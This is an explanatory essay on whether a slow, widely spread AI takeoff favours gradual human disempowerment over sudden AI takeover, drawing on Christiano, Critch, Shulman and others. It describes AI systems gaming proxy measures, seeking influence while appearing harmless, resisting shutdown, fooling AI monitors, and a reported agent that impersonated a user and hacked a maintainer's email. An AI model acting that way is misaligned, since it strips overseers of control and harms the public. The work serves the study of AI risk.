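# Why a slow, widely spread AI takeoff favours gradual disempowerment over sudden takeover

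## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In the study of AI risk, a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it and transforms the world. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how abrupt it will be, and many of them think the speed affects what is likely to go wrong. One claim is that if takeoff is gradual and AI spreads widely, the main danger shifts from a single AI system seizing power to many AI systems taking over the work of the economy and the state, until people can no longer steer either.

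A sudden takeover is an event that could be dated. For example, a laboratory might train a system far more capable than anything before it. The system might then conceal its aims, copy itself onto computers outside the laboratory's control, and within a few weeks disable everyone who could have shut it down.

Suppose instead that a bank gives its trading to AI because a competitor did so and made more money. A ministry uses AI first to sort benefit claims, then to decide them, and then to draft the rules for deciding them. After ten years, the bank's directors try to overrule the software, and the share price falls because the software had the better strategy. The minister wants to change how benefits work, but no longer has staff who understand the system well enough to do it. Nobody broke in, and someone with the proper authority signed every contract. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem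 profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a similar sequence. At the start, the first firms and politicians to hand work to AI benefit from it, so their competitors copy them.

### What "slow" can mean

AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers have timed this change in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares the two best-known methods. One, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, measures the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. On this measure, a takeoff is slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

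The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth in 2018, and the forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reproduces his definition. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. A takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

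Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, world output doubles in four years, faster than it ever has before, and then grows faster still. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, more than six times the 3 percent rate at which output doubles in about 23 years. In the essay passages debated in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano says that the real disagreement is about the time before superintelligence. On the fast view, annual growth jumps from 3 percent to 3,000 percent, whereas on the slow view it stays around 30 percent for a while first, so AI has a larger effect on the world sooner.

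The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that this usage misleads almost everyone. Commenters disagreed about whether Christiano's scenario meant about 18 months or closer to five to ten years. One pointed out that some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months, and others if it lasts more than ten years.

"Slow" can mean at least three different things. One is calendar time, or how long the takeoff lasts, which people often confuse with when it begins. Another is smoothness, or whether capability climbs steadily or jumps. A takeoff can be both smooth and short. A commenter under the same post gave an example. Suppose that the first AI able to transform the world needs a third as much computing power as superintelligence does, and that developers keep scaling up at a rapid but steady rate. They might pass both points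 within a year without any jump in capability. The post itself goes further and suggests that smooth progress may reach the end of the takeoff sooner, because developers start using AI to build better AI early on instead of only near the end.

The third term is diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, governments and daily life, as distinct from growth in what the best systems can do. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people widely use it; and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. The gaps between them can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but that comparison somewhat overstates how fast AI is spreading, since opening an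 account is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory or a ministry around a new machine.

Capability and diffusion can therefore proceed at different speeds. Laboratories could advance rapidly while the world outside changes little, or modest improvements could spread quickly enough to remake the economy. The claim about gradual disempowerment concerns the second case, or at least worlds where diffusion roughly keeps pace with capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, doubts that diffusion will keep up. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thinks the world could end before self-driving cars go on sale to ordinary buyers, because regulators can delay the cars but not the catastrophe.

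Christiano's measure mixes smoothness with diffusion, since output doubles only if people use the AI. A smooth takeoff that stayed inside a few laboratories would fail his test for "slow". A better measure for the present claim may be how quickly the fraction of world economic activity attributable to autonomous AI systems rises. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* credits this measure to the researcher Tobias Baumann, and it tracks the handover more closely.

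For this claim, a slow takeoff is one without a sudden jump in capability, in which weaker systems are already changing the economy before the strongest arrive. It need not take decades. In a fast takeoff, capability jumps within days to months, before society has adapted to the earlier systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Bostrom would have called that a moderate takeoff. Whether it is slow in the sense used here depends on how steadily capability grows over the 18 months and how much AI has already changed the economy by then.

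### Two ways of losing control

A sudden takeover is a short, identifiable event in which AI systems seize control against human resistance. In the standard story, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It also has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Misalignment gives the AI its reason to attack, and it would probably lose without such a lead.

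Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. It can happen without a seizure of power. Christiano sketched something close to it in 2019, in one of two stories about how AI could fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its name and its fullest statement. It defines people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This is a demanding standard, since someone who loses a job to AI but can still vote, buy and organise to some effect does not meet it.

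Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" risk. In her accumulative scenario, smaller harms from AI pile up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without a collapse, in an economy that grows briskly throughout.

The word "misaligned" also needs a broader meaning. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to institutions as well as AI systems, so a market or a government is misaligned when it no longer produces what people want. This can happen even if every AI system inside it follows instructions. Managers usually set a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as reported crime for actual crime. If a police department told its AI to reduce reported crime, the AI could do so by making crimes tedious to report. The department would then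 be failing at its job even though the AI had followed its instructions. Someone who thinks AI safety means making each system follow its instructions would miss this failure.

A multipolar world has many powerful actors or AI systems, none of which controls the rest. Gradual disempowerment usually happens in such a world. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. But a sudden takeover is also possible in a multipolar world, because many AI systems could turn on people together. Kulveit and colleagues contrast gradual disempowerment with abrupt scenarios, including this kind of coordinated betrayal.

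### The argument as a chain

With the terms in place, the argument has six steps.

1. AI capability grows without a sudden jump, so useful but limited systems arrive before overwhelming ones.
2. Rivals keep pace with the leader and deploy what they have, so capable AI spreads through firms and governments.
3. Many AI systems gain influence legally, because owners, managers and officials give it to them.
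4. People become unnecessary, in that the economy and the state can run without their work, taxes or cooperation.
5. Institutions stop serving people, since they no longer depend on them.
6. By the time the loss is obvious, nobody is in a position to reverse it.

Every step of this argument can be disputed. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that limited systems must have large effects before the strongest ones appear. In the 2021 exchange, he points out that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology of humans but nowhere near 10 percent of the effect on the environment. If AI resembles brains in this respect, there may never be a period of years with useful but limited systems.

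Smooth progress does not guarantee that rivals keep up, either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that if AI helps to design its successors, the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind grows, and one winner taking everything becomes more likely. By contrast, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* takes a slow, continuous takeoff to mean more actors and more widely available models than if one laboratory leapt ahead.

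The mathematics behind this is short. A common model, which Ord examines, makes the rate of improvement proportional to current capability raised to some power *r*:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is capability and k is a constant. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and a rival six months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If capability doubles every six months, for example, that fraction is a half. When *r* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and the fraction shrinks even if the rival stays exactly six months behind. It might fall from a half to a quarter and eventually to a hundredth. The leader can therefore end up with a decisive strategic advantage without any sudden jump in capability.

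The steps about influence and replacement depend on competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that do not. This seems plausible for a trading desk but less obvious for hospitals, courts or schools, where liability, licensing and public hostility could hold AI back for a long time. Sarma and colleagues list such obstacles among the reasons to expect slow diffusion.

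The claim that institutions would stop serving people rests on assumptions about why they serve people now. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of it to what can be called implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. They add that its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. For the same reason, nobody has seen how well elections, courts and constitutions would hold up without it, and they might hold up badly. Readers who think governments serve people mainly because people vote will find this step much weaker than readers who think governments listen because they need taxpayers and soldiers.

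People might reverse gradual disempowerment by fighting back early. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the leading gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They omit the strikes, political movements and open conflict that usually accompany large social changes and could divert this one.

This six-step argument is less likely to hold than it seems. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, all six would hold about 26 percent of the time. A failed step would not necessarily be good news, because if rivals fail to keep pace, for instance, the risk may again be that a single system seizes control.

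### More of the risk, or more risk

The claim that a slow, widely spread takeoff "favours" gradual disempowerment could mean two things, which people easily confuse. It could mean that gradual disempowerment makes up a larger share of the total risk of catastrophe, or that gradual disempowerment itself becomes more probable.

Some invented numbers show the difference. If a fast takeoff carries a 20 percent chance of sudden takeover and a 5 percent chance of gradual disempowerment, gradual disempowerment is a fifth of the total. If the chance of sudden takeover falls to 5 percent in a slow takeoff and the chance of gradual disempowerment stays at 5 percent, gradual disempowerment's share rises to half, but it is no more likely than before. Its level rises only if its own chance increases, for example to 15 percent.

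The two readings need different evidence. The share rises if a slow takeoff makes sudden takeover less likely and does not reduce gradual disempowerment by as much. Showing that the level rises requires a mechanism by which gradual progress or wide diffusion makes people lose influence they would otherwise have kept. The share matters for deciding how to divide effort between the two dangers, and the level matters for deciding how much effort gradual disempowerment deserves.

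Published estimates rarely settle which reading is right. 80,000 Hours gives no number and describes itself as very uncertain. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, estimated an additional 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is an estimate of the level. Calculating the share would also require his estimate for the other ways AI could end in catastrophe, and telling whether a slow takeoff raises the level would require his estimate of the same risk under a fast one.

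## 2002 to 2019: from one runaway system to many systems in ordinary use

The older picture of AI catastrophe involves a single machine. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligence the wrong goals, and that it would be capable enough to wipe them out in pursuing those goals. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This scenario depends on one system being so far ahead that nobody can stop it, and banks, ministries and rival companies play no part in it.

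Bostrom classed this as a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster that ends intelligent life that originated on Earth. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in.

He also had a category for slow disasters, which he called whimpers. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably changes until the things people value have vanished or survive only in traces. Evolutionary pressure could cause this. If some members of a future society use all their resources to copy themselves, while others use part of theirs for music and friendship, then after enough generations nearly everyone will descend from the copiers. Music could gradually disappear this way without anyone deciding to abolish it.

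A whimper resembles gradual disempowerment in that competition causes the damage and there is no attacker. But Bostrom was describing a "posthuman" civilisation, one already far beyond present human abilities, and he worried that its values would decay. Gradual disempowerment could happen within a few years to people much like those alive today, and the worry is that they would no longer be in charge. These are different worries, because people could stay in charge and still let their values decay.

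In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff, in which AI takes years or decades to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, would probably be safer than a fast one. Safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which might make their work several times more valuable. Ordinary people would start to worry, and public support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change. Perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work would get done as before.

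They also expected a slow takeoff to be more multipolar, because a company that built human-level AI would probably license copies of it, and competitors would have time to catch up. They were unsure whether this was good overall, though it would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one for a while and leave the world less exposed to a single system that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel.

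The essay already contains half of the later argument, that a multipolar takeoff would raise gradual disempowerment's share of the total risk. It gives no reason to think the risk of gradual disempowerment itself would rise. Its optimism also depends on people noticing the danger while they can still act, which Christiano came to doubt.

### Part I: proxy goals

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that AI failure would probably not match the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He told two stories of failure, both assuming that nobody solves "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

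Part I starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. Software can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever persuades him. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. That task requires understanding why one piece of advice is better than another. Christiano draws the same contrast between raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live well, and between increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources.

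Goals that are easy to measure already have an advantage in business and politics. Christiano expects machine learning to increase that advantage, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. At present, people can reason together about what future they want and have some power to steer towards it. As AI improves, that reasoning loses influence to methods refined by trial and error.

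He then follows several institutions as their proxy goals come apart from what people wanted:

- Corporations serve consumers as measured by profit. Eventually most of the profit comes from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in these corporations and try to use the money to change the world. They end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have had an effect.
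- Police forces reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. In time they do it by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators pass laws that appear to solve problems. In the end, the laws work by making it harder for voters to see the problems at all.

Andrew Critch developed the corporate case in 2021, in a story about automated companies that gradually stop serving people.

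Christiano thinks people would notice and fix such problems for a while, by choosing better proxies and banning particular abuses, but that this would eventually stop working. The earlier example of the police department whose AI made crimes tedious to report illustrates his reasoning. The chief replaces the crime count with a telephone survey about how safe people feel. The software learns that sending a reassuring text message the day before the survey raises the scores, so she bans the messages. Thirty rounds later, nobody in the department can tell why the scores are rising, and she buys a second AI to look for abuses. She has to judge that AI by some measure too, perhaps the number of abuses it reports, and it can raise that number by reporting trivial ones.

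By then, AI also does the repair work, using trial and error to meet a measurable target. Christiano writes that by the end, anyone attempting a large-scale fix faces the combined effort of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

This is the least secure part of the story, because it assumes that the tools for checking AI have the same measurement problem as the AI they check, and that better tools won't arrive in time. Both assumptions could be false. People can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced themselves, and if AI makes that easier, the chief's second system may help.

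If Christiano is right, there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem, and populist movements would demand reform without identifying the real cause. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Experts would disagree in good faith, because people really would get richer for a while and the problems would resemble familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying or self-serving officials. Someone could fairly ask whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of the shareholders or corrupt officials who would otherwise be in control.

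Cotton-Barratt and Ord hoped that a slow takeoff would alarm the public. But people might have years to react and spend them arguing about whether they needed to.

### Part II: influence-seeking and sudden collapse

Part I describes systems that do what people measure, and Part II describes systems that act to increase their own influence, as a corrupt bureaucracy or a company obsessed with growth does. Christiano argues that training can select for such systems. It tries out a huge number of policies (ways of turning inputs into actions) and keeps those that score well. Once some policies understand the world in detail, a policy aimed at influence will also score well, because scoring well is how a system gets deployed and trusted, and the score alone can't distinguish it from a policy that simply does the job.

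He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. It might do so often, because many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. It might do so less often, because training changes policies a little at a time and could settle on something roughly right before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But if the system's grasp of its goal is still imperfect by then, a slight increase in influence-seeking could improve its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal would. He thinks influence-seeking is very plausible by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that training would produce it almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

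Removing influence-seeking behaviour after it appears would be hard. If developers give more influence to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. A test works only while the tester understands something the tested system doesn't. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, they have to do much of the testing, and the same selection pressure applies to the AI testers.

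Very little may happen for years. Influence-seeking systems make money for their owners, give sensible policy advice and look harmless. Occasionally one fails spectacularly. For example, an automated company disappears with its money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when somebody tries to switch it off. People broadly understand the danger but can't agree on how large it is, and reducing it is expensive. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see the medium-sized failure that might have made them act.

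Meanwhile, society grows more dependent on these systems until it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. Until then, a system benefits from behaving well because people can replace it if it misbehaves. After that, it has more to gain from controlling what is left after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

The trigger would probably be an outside shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would respond badly and make the disturbance worse. This would push other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and some of them would fail too. Frightened people would also make mistakes. Ordinary disasters can unfold in much the same way, but the survivors of this one would share the world with capable influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't remove.

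Part II describes a sudden collapse during a slow takeoff. A bank can weaken for ten years and then fail in an afternoon when enough depositors ask for their money at once, and dependence on AI could work the same way. Slow progress in AI means that people become dependent slowly, but they could still lose control quickly once something sets off the failure. If AI systems then seize the remaining control against human resistance, that is a sudden takeover, even though a slow takeoff is supposed to favour gradual disempowerment.

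Christiano also allows for a quieter version. As armies and bureaucracies automate, leaders may one day give an order that is not carried out. They might try to respond through other parts of the same automated system and find that those don't carry out orders either.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described this widely automated world in more detail and called it the setting of the single most likely catastrophe. In this world, AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand the most important fields and nobody can judge the AI's decisions directly, so developers increasingly train AI on the results of those decisions. AI also does most of the monitoring of other AI. Christiano thought such a world might not be far off, because if economic impact doubles every year, it grows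 from billions of dollars to trillions in ten years.

In Christiano's optimistic futures, too, the AI systems could take over if they all acted together, and people are safe because the systems would not try. The good and bad outcomes differ in how the systems respond to correction. If a developer penalises a system for tampering with a log file, the system may learn not to tamper, or to tamper only where nobody will find out. Christiano said it was unclear which one a system would learn, and expected experiments to give clear evidence before the danger became real.

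### What he said about speed

*What failure looks like* is an early statement of how AI could fail in a slow takeoff, but Christiano writes in it that both problems he describes are worse when progress is relatively fast. They still frighten him even if the world has several years. In the comments, he explains that he wanted to show what failure looks like when business goes on more or less as usual. Someone who doubts that takeoff will be fast could then see that the risk doesn't depend on speed.

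The post assumes reasonably broad deployment of AI, which he thinks becomes less and less likely as progress gets faster. With a fast enough takeoff, he expects something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems occurring within an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

They could plausibly carry over. A laboratory that uses AI to do its research has to score that research somehow, and the scores are proxy goals. If thousands of AI agents write the code, run the experiments and check each other's work, the staff may understand their own laboratory about as well as the police chief understood her survey. In Part I, voters, investors and consumers also lose their influence bit by bit. That would not happen if the whole process took place in one company over a few months, and most of them would still have their jobs and votes when control was lost.

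Christiano's condition therefore supports the claim about shares, because the gradual story requires broad deployment, which speed makes less likely. On levels it points the other way, because he thinks speed aggravates the underlying problems. In 2021 and 2022, researchers sorted such scenarios by speed and examined more systematically which assumptions the slow and fast ones each require.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, described how wide diffusion might not last either. Human organisations get harder to coordinate as they grow, but AI systems might avoid most of that difficulty by merging or copying one another. Some countries would forbid AI-run companies from merging, while others, seeking an edge, would allow it, until a single AI controlled a whole national economy. With that decisive advantage, it could then turn on people. Christiano replied that this would compound the risks he had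 described without changing their broad outline.

### Whether it ends with armies

The strongest criticism in the comments came from Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk. He thought Christiano's wording misled readers into believing that nobody uses force in these stories, and pointed to a Vox article that described the first story as one in which humanity becomes irrelevant without necessarily dying out. Shulman argued that by the time AI runs the economy, every effective army would be robotic. AI systems with bad goals would end up controlling or creating that military power, and people could not fight back even if they were united.

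Christiano conceded that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II, and said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. He still thought failure would come before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways for humanity to lose.

Christiano defended his position on Part I for longer. He thought developers probably could build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions whose predicted results, shown on video, people rate as acceptable. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine. Shulman replied that Christiano had himself written about an AI that tampers with the camera. They disagreed partly because Christiano thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The failures he found realistic were therefore near misses, in which developers had dealt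 with crude problems like tampered cameras but missed subtler ones. Someone who expects developers to fail badly has no reason to focus on near misses.

But he conceded that Part I was misleading about how long the period it describes would last. That period is the last in which people could have changed the outcome, and to an onlooker it might be quite short. He expected a robot takeover to follow soon afterwards, perhaps on the order of a year later. On this account, gradual disempowerment is mostly a temporary stage on the way to a takeover, though it still matters most because nobody can change the outcome afterwards.

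Shulman doubted that the stage would last even that long. He argued that people who have fairly well-aligned AI will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like feeds designed to maximise clicks, while people who have lost the power to do that will go on to lose nearly everything. He could imagine a mixed outcome, in which the United States and China fall to their own AI systems while Japan's AI and robot army stay under human control, but he expected one extreme or the other.

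His argument is strongest if alignment is either solved or unsolved. If AI can do some tasks well but unnoticeably fail at those nobody can score, including improving alignment, then alignment could stay partly solved in a society for longer than he allowed.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) disputes the military ending too. He names Shulman among those who have told such stories and argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than they suggest. He worries more about poorly controlled AI in military settings, which could do great harm without any takeover. If he is right, a gradual loss of control need not end in a coup within a year, and Part I could last a long time.

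### Christiano in November 2026

Seven years later, Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Field's Forbes Australia article *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

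Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be making the decisions that matter on Earth. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, but hoped the true figure was lower because governments might step in. When asked about the coming year in an interview published the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down.

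Christiano (2026) gives speed as the reason in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He argues that AI may soon do all the work of AI research, so that each improvement yields more and better AI researchers. He is extremely uncertain about when this might happen, and thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

His scenario has also changed. The 2019 stories began with AI at work throughout the economy, but the one he told Patel begins inside a single AI company. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the government.

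This need not be a change of mind, because it is close to what Christiano's 2019 condition implies. He wrote in 2019 that in a fast enough takeoff the same problems would occur inside a laboratory, and he now thinks such a takeoff may be under way within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing.

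Some of the evidence he now cites also fits Part I of the earlier post, which predicted that systems judged by results would learn to manage the people judging them. He described a Claude agent that, given a challenge, posted malicious code on GitHub. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and it hacked the maintainer's email. This is only one agent on one task, and it seems to have been trying to complete the task rather than to gain influence for later.

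The lectures also describe Part I's confusion about whether anything has gone wrong, but in a fast-moving crisis. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. If a government then tried to shut it down, a person on the street might not be able to tell whether the problem was the AI, or a government or technology company abusing it.

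The claim that a slow, widely spread takeoff favours gradual disempowerment only covers slow takeoffs, so none of this refutes it. But while some people cite *What failure looks like* in its support, that paper's author now thinks much of the near-term danger comes from a fast takeoff. Even in 2019, only one of his two stories was gradual to the end, and he thought that one might be over in about a year.

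## 2021: automated companies that stop serving people, at two speeds

Both of Christiano's 2019 stories assume that nobody has solved intent alignment. Andrew Critch thought competition could do similar damage even if developers made progress on that problem. In March 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Some unfold slowly and others within about two years. Critch asked readers not to focus on speed, because he thought the same processes could operate at either pace.

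### Processes that outlast their participants

A robust agent-agnostic process is a pattern in a group's behaviour that tends to continue whichever members carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and different people can be in front at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere might be easier than keeping just one member away from the restaurant.

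Critch thinks competition pushes companies to stop relying on human managers. Suppose a steel company requires a human manager to approve every contract. It delivers later than a rival with no managers, so it loses customers. The company then drops the rule or shrinks, and either way more of the world's steel comes from firms without managers. Shutting down the rival would only make room for a third company. Repairing the AI inside one firm has the same limitation if the repaired version is slower or costs more to run. If it were just as fast and cheap, the firm could keep it and lose nothing. Much of the later argument with Christiano depended on whether the repaired version would be slower or more expensive.

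Critch describes two kinds of remedy and considers both valuable and arguably necessary. Developers could give each AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, and governments and companies could reduce the competitive pressure and change the rules under which firms deal with each other. He also thinks some of these processes are good, and supports a proposal for regulators to compete in something like a market so that they keep up with the technology.

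### The production web

The slow story starts with a breakthrough in AI that can plan and use language. Software companies use it to build management assistants that read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff, and it soon replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that don't use it fall behind.

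The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, so they do more and more business with each other. A group of them forms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these firms make everything they need to run without outside input. Critch calls this group the production web. One member develops AI engineers, which then improve the AI managers. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

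The companies supply the public with huge amounts of cheap goods, which makes them hard to challenge in court because competition cases mostly depend on whether consumers are worse off. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content.

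Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. But by then people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need anyone's goodwill, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out.

Critch tells the story twice more with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the other, banks automate themselves instead of losing the business, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) later retells the story and adds that governments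 have reason to want these companies, since they bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals.

All three versions end the same way, which is meant to show that the outcome depends little on the order of events or who takes part. This is weak evidence, since Critch wrote all three endings. The stories also depend on firms quickly adopting whatever is most efficient. One commenter pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may object to being served by machines.

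### The flash economy

In the fast version, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and wants people to use it. On the same day, it releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which are programs that hold money and make contracts without a human manager. The DAOs look for deals businesses could make with each other, arrange them by email, and take a cut.

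Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and by day 90 many can predict very reliably how human institutions will behave. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have agreements with almost every major company. Within six months, construction has begun on mines, robot factories and well-defended facilities.

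In the second half of the year, one rich DAO buys real estate companies and starts giving away solar-powered houses. It hires about 100,000 carpenters, who work alongside robots and finish 10,000 houses a day. By the end of the year, more robots have raised the rate to 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might have objected to falling house prices get free cars and yachts. Some religious leaders call it a miracle.

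Early in the second year, a DAO arranges for every nuclear power to give up its weapons, using armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day until its materials run out. If materials never ran short, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The story, like that of the production web, ends with people unable to stop the companies or survive alongside them. Critch took no position on how fast this could really happen.

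### What the speed changes

| | Production web | Flash economy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Management software from competing companies | Free bargaining software |
| Time for AI to spread through business | A few years | About five months |
| Government response | Audits and reporting rules, which looser countries undercut | Some officials worry, but too late to coordinate |
| What people get | Cheap goods and generous retirement packages | Free houses, food and cars |
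| Who is in charge near the end | Many companies across several industries | Three DAOs that divide the Earth between them |
| How it ends | Resources that people need run out | The same |

In the fast version, hardly anyone outside boardrooms and intelligence agencies notices how much of the economy DAOs influence until construction is under way. The slow version gives governments time to investigate, pass laws and see what other countries do, but they still fail because each has a reason to go easier on the companies than its neighbours do. The extra time therefore helps only if countries can agree on how to use it.

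Prosperity hides the danger in both stories. In the production web, it is mostly a by-product of efficient firms selling things, whereas in the fast story the DAOs use gifts and selected news to prevent opposition. The fast story also ends with far fewer actors and some outright coercion. The DAOs send armed drones to heads of state, which looks more like the start of a sudden takeover than gradual disempowerment.

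In Critch's other fast story, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and promise to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a second version, people read the system's output and decide whether to retaliate, but they have the same false information and orders. Critch notes that a slower war would leave more opportunities for someone to make peace, so extinction may be more likely in a fast one.

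In the flash economy, people hand over the economy step by step during a fast takeoff, so such a handover doesn't require a slow one. But the scenario requires AI to spread almost as fast as its capabilities grow. Nearly every large company has to sign contracts with a new kind of business within five months, which is less time than many would need to change their payroll software. Critch accounts for this speed by having the DAOs persuade the companies. Christiano had written in 2019 that broad deployment becomes less likely as progress gets faster. If he was right, few fast takeoffs would look like this one.

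A commenter on the essay came close to claiming that a slow takeoff favours gradual disempowerment. He thought slower progress would reduce the danger from failures involving many systems, but would reduce the danger from a single system much more. Failures involving many systems would then be the dominant risk in a slow enough takeoff. On this view, a slow takeoff lowers the risk from gradual disempowerment but raises its share of the total risk.

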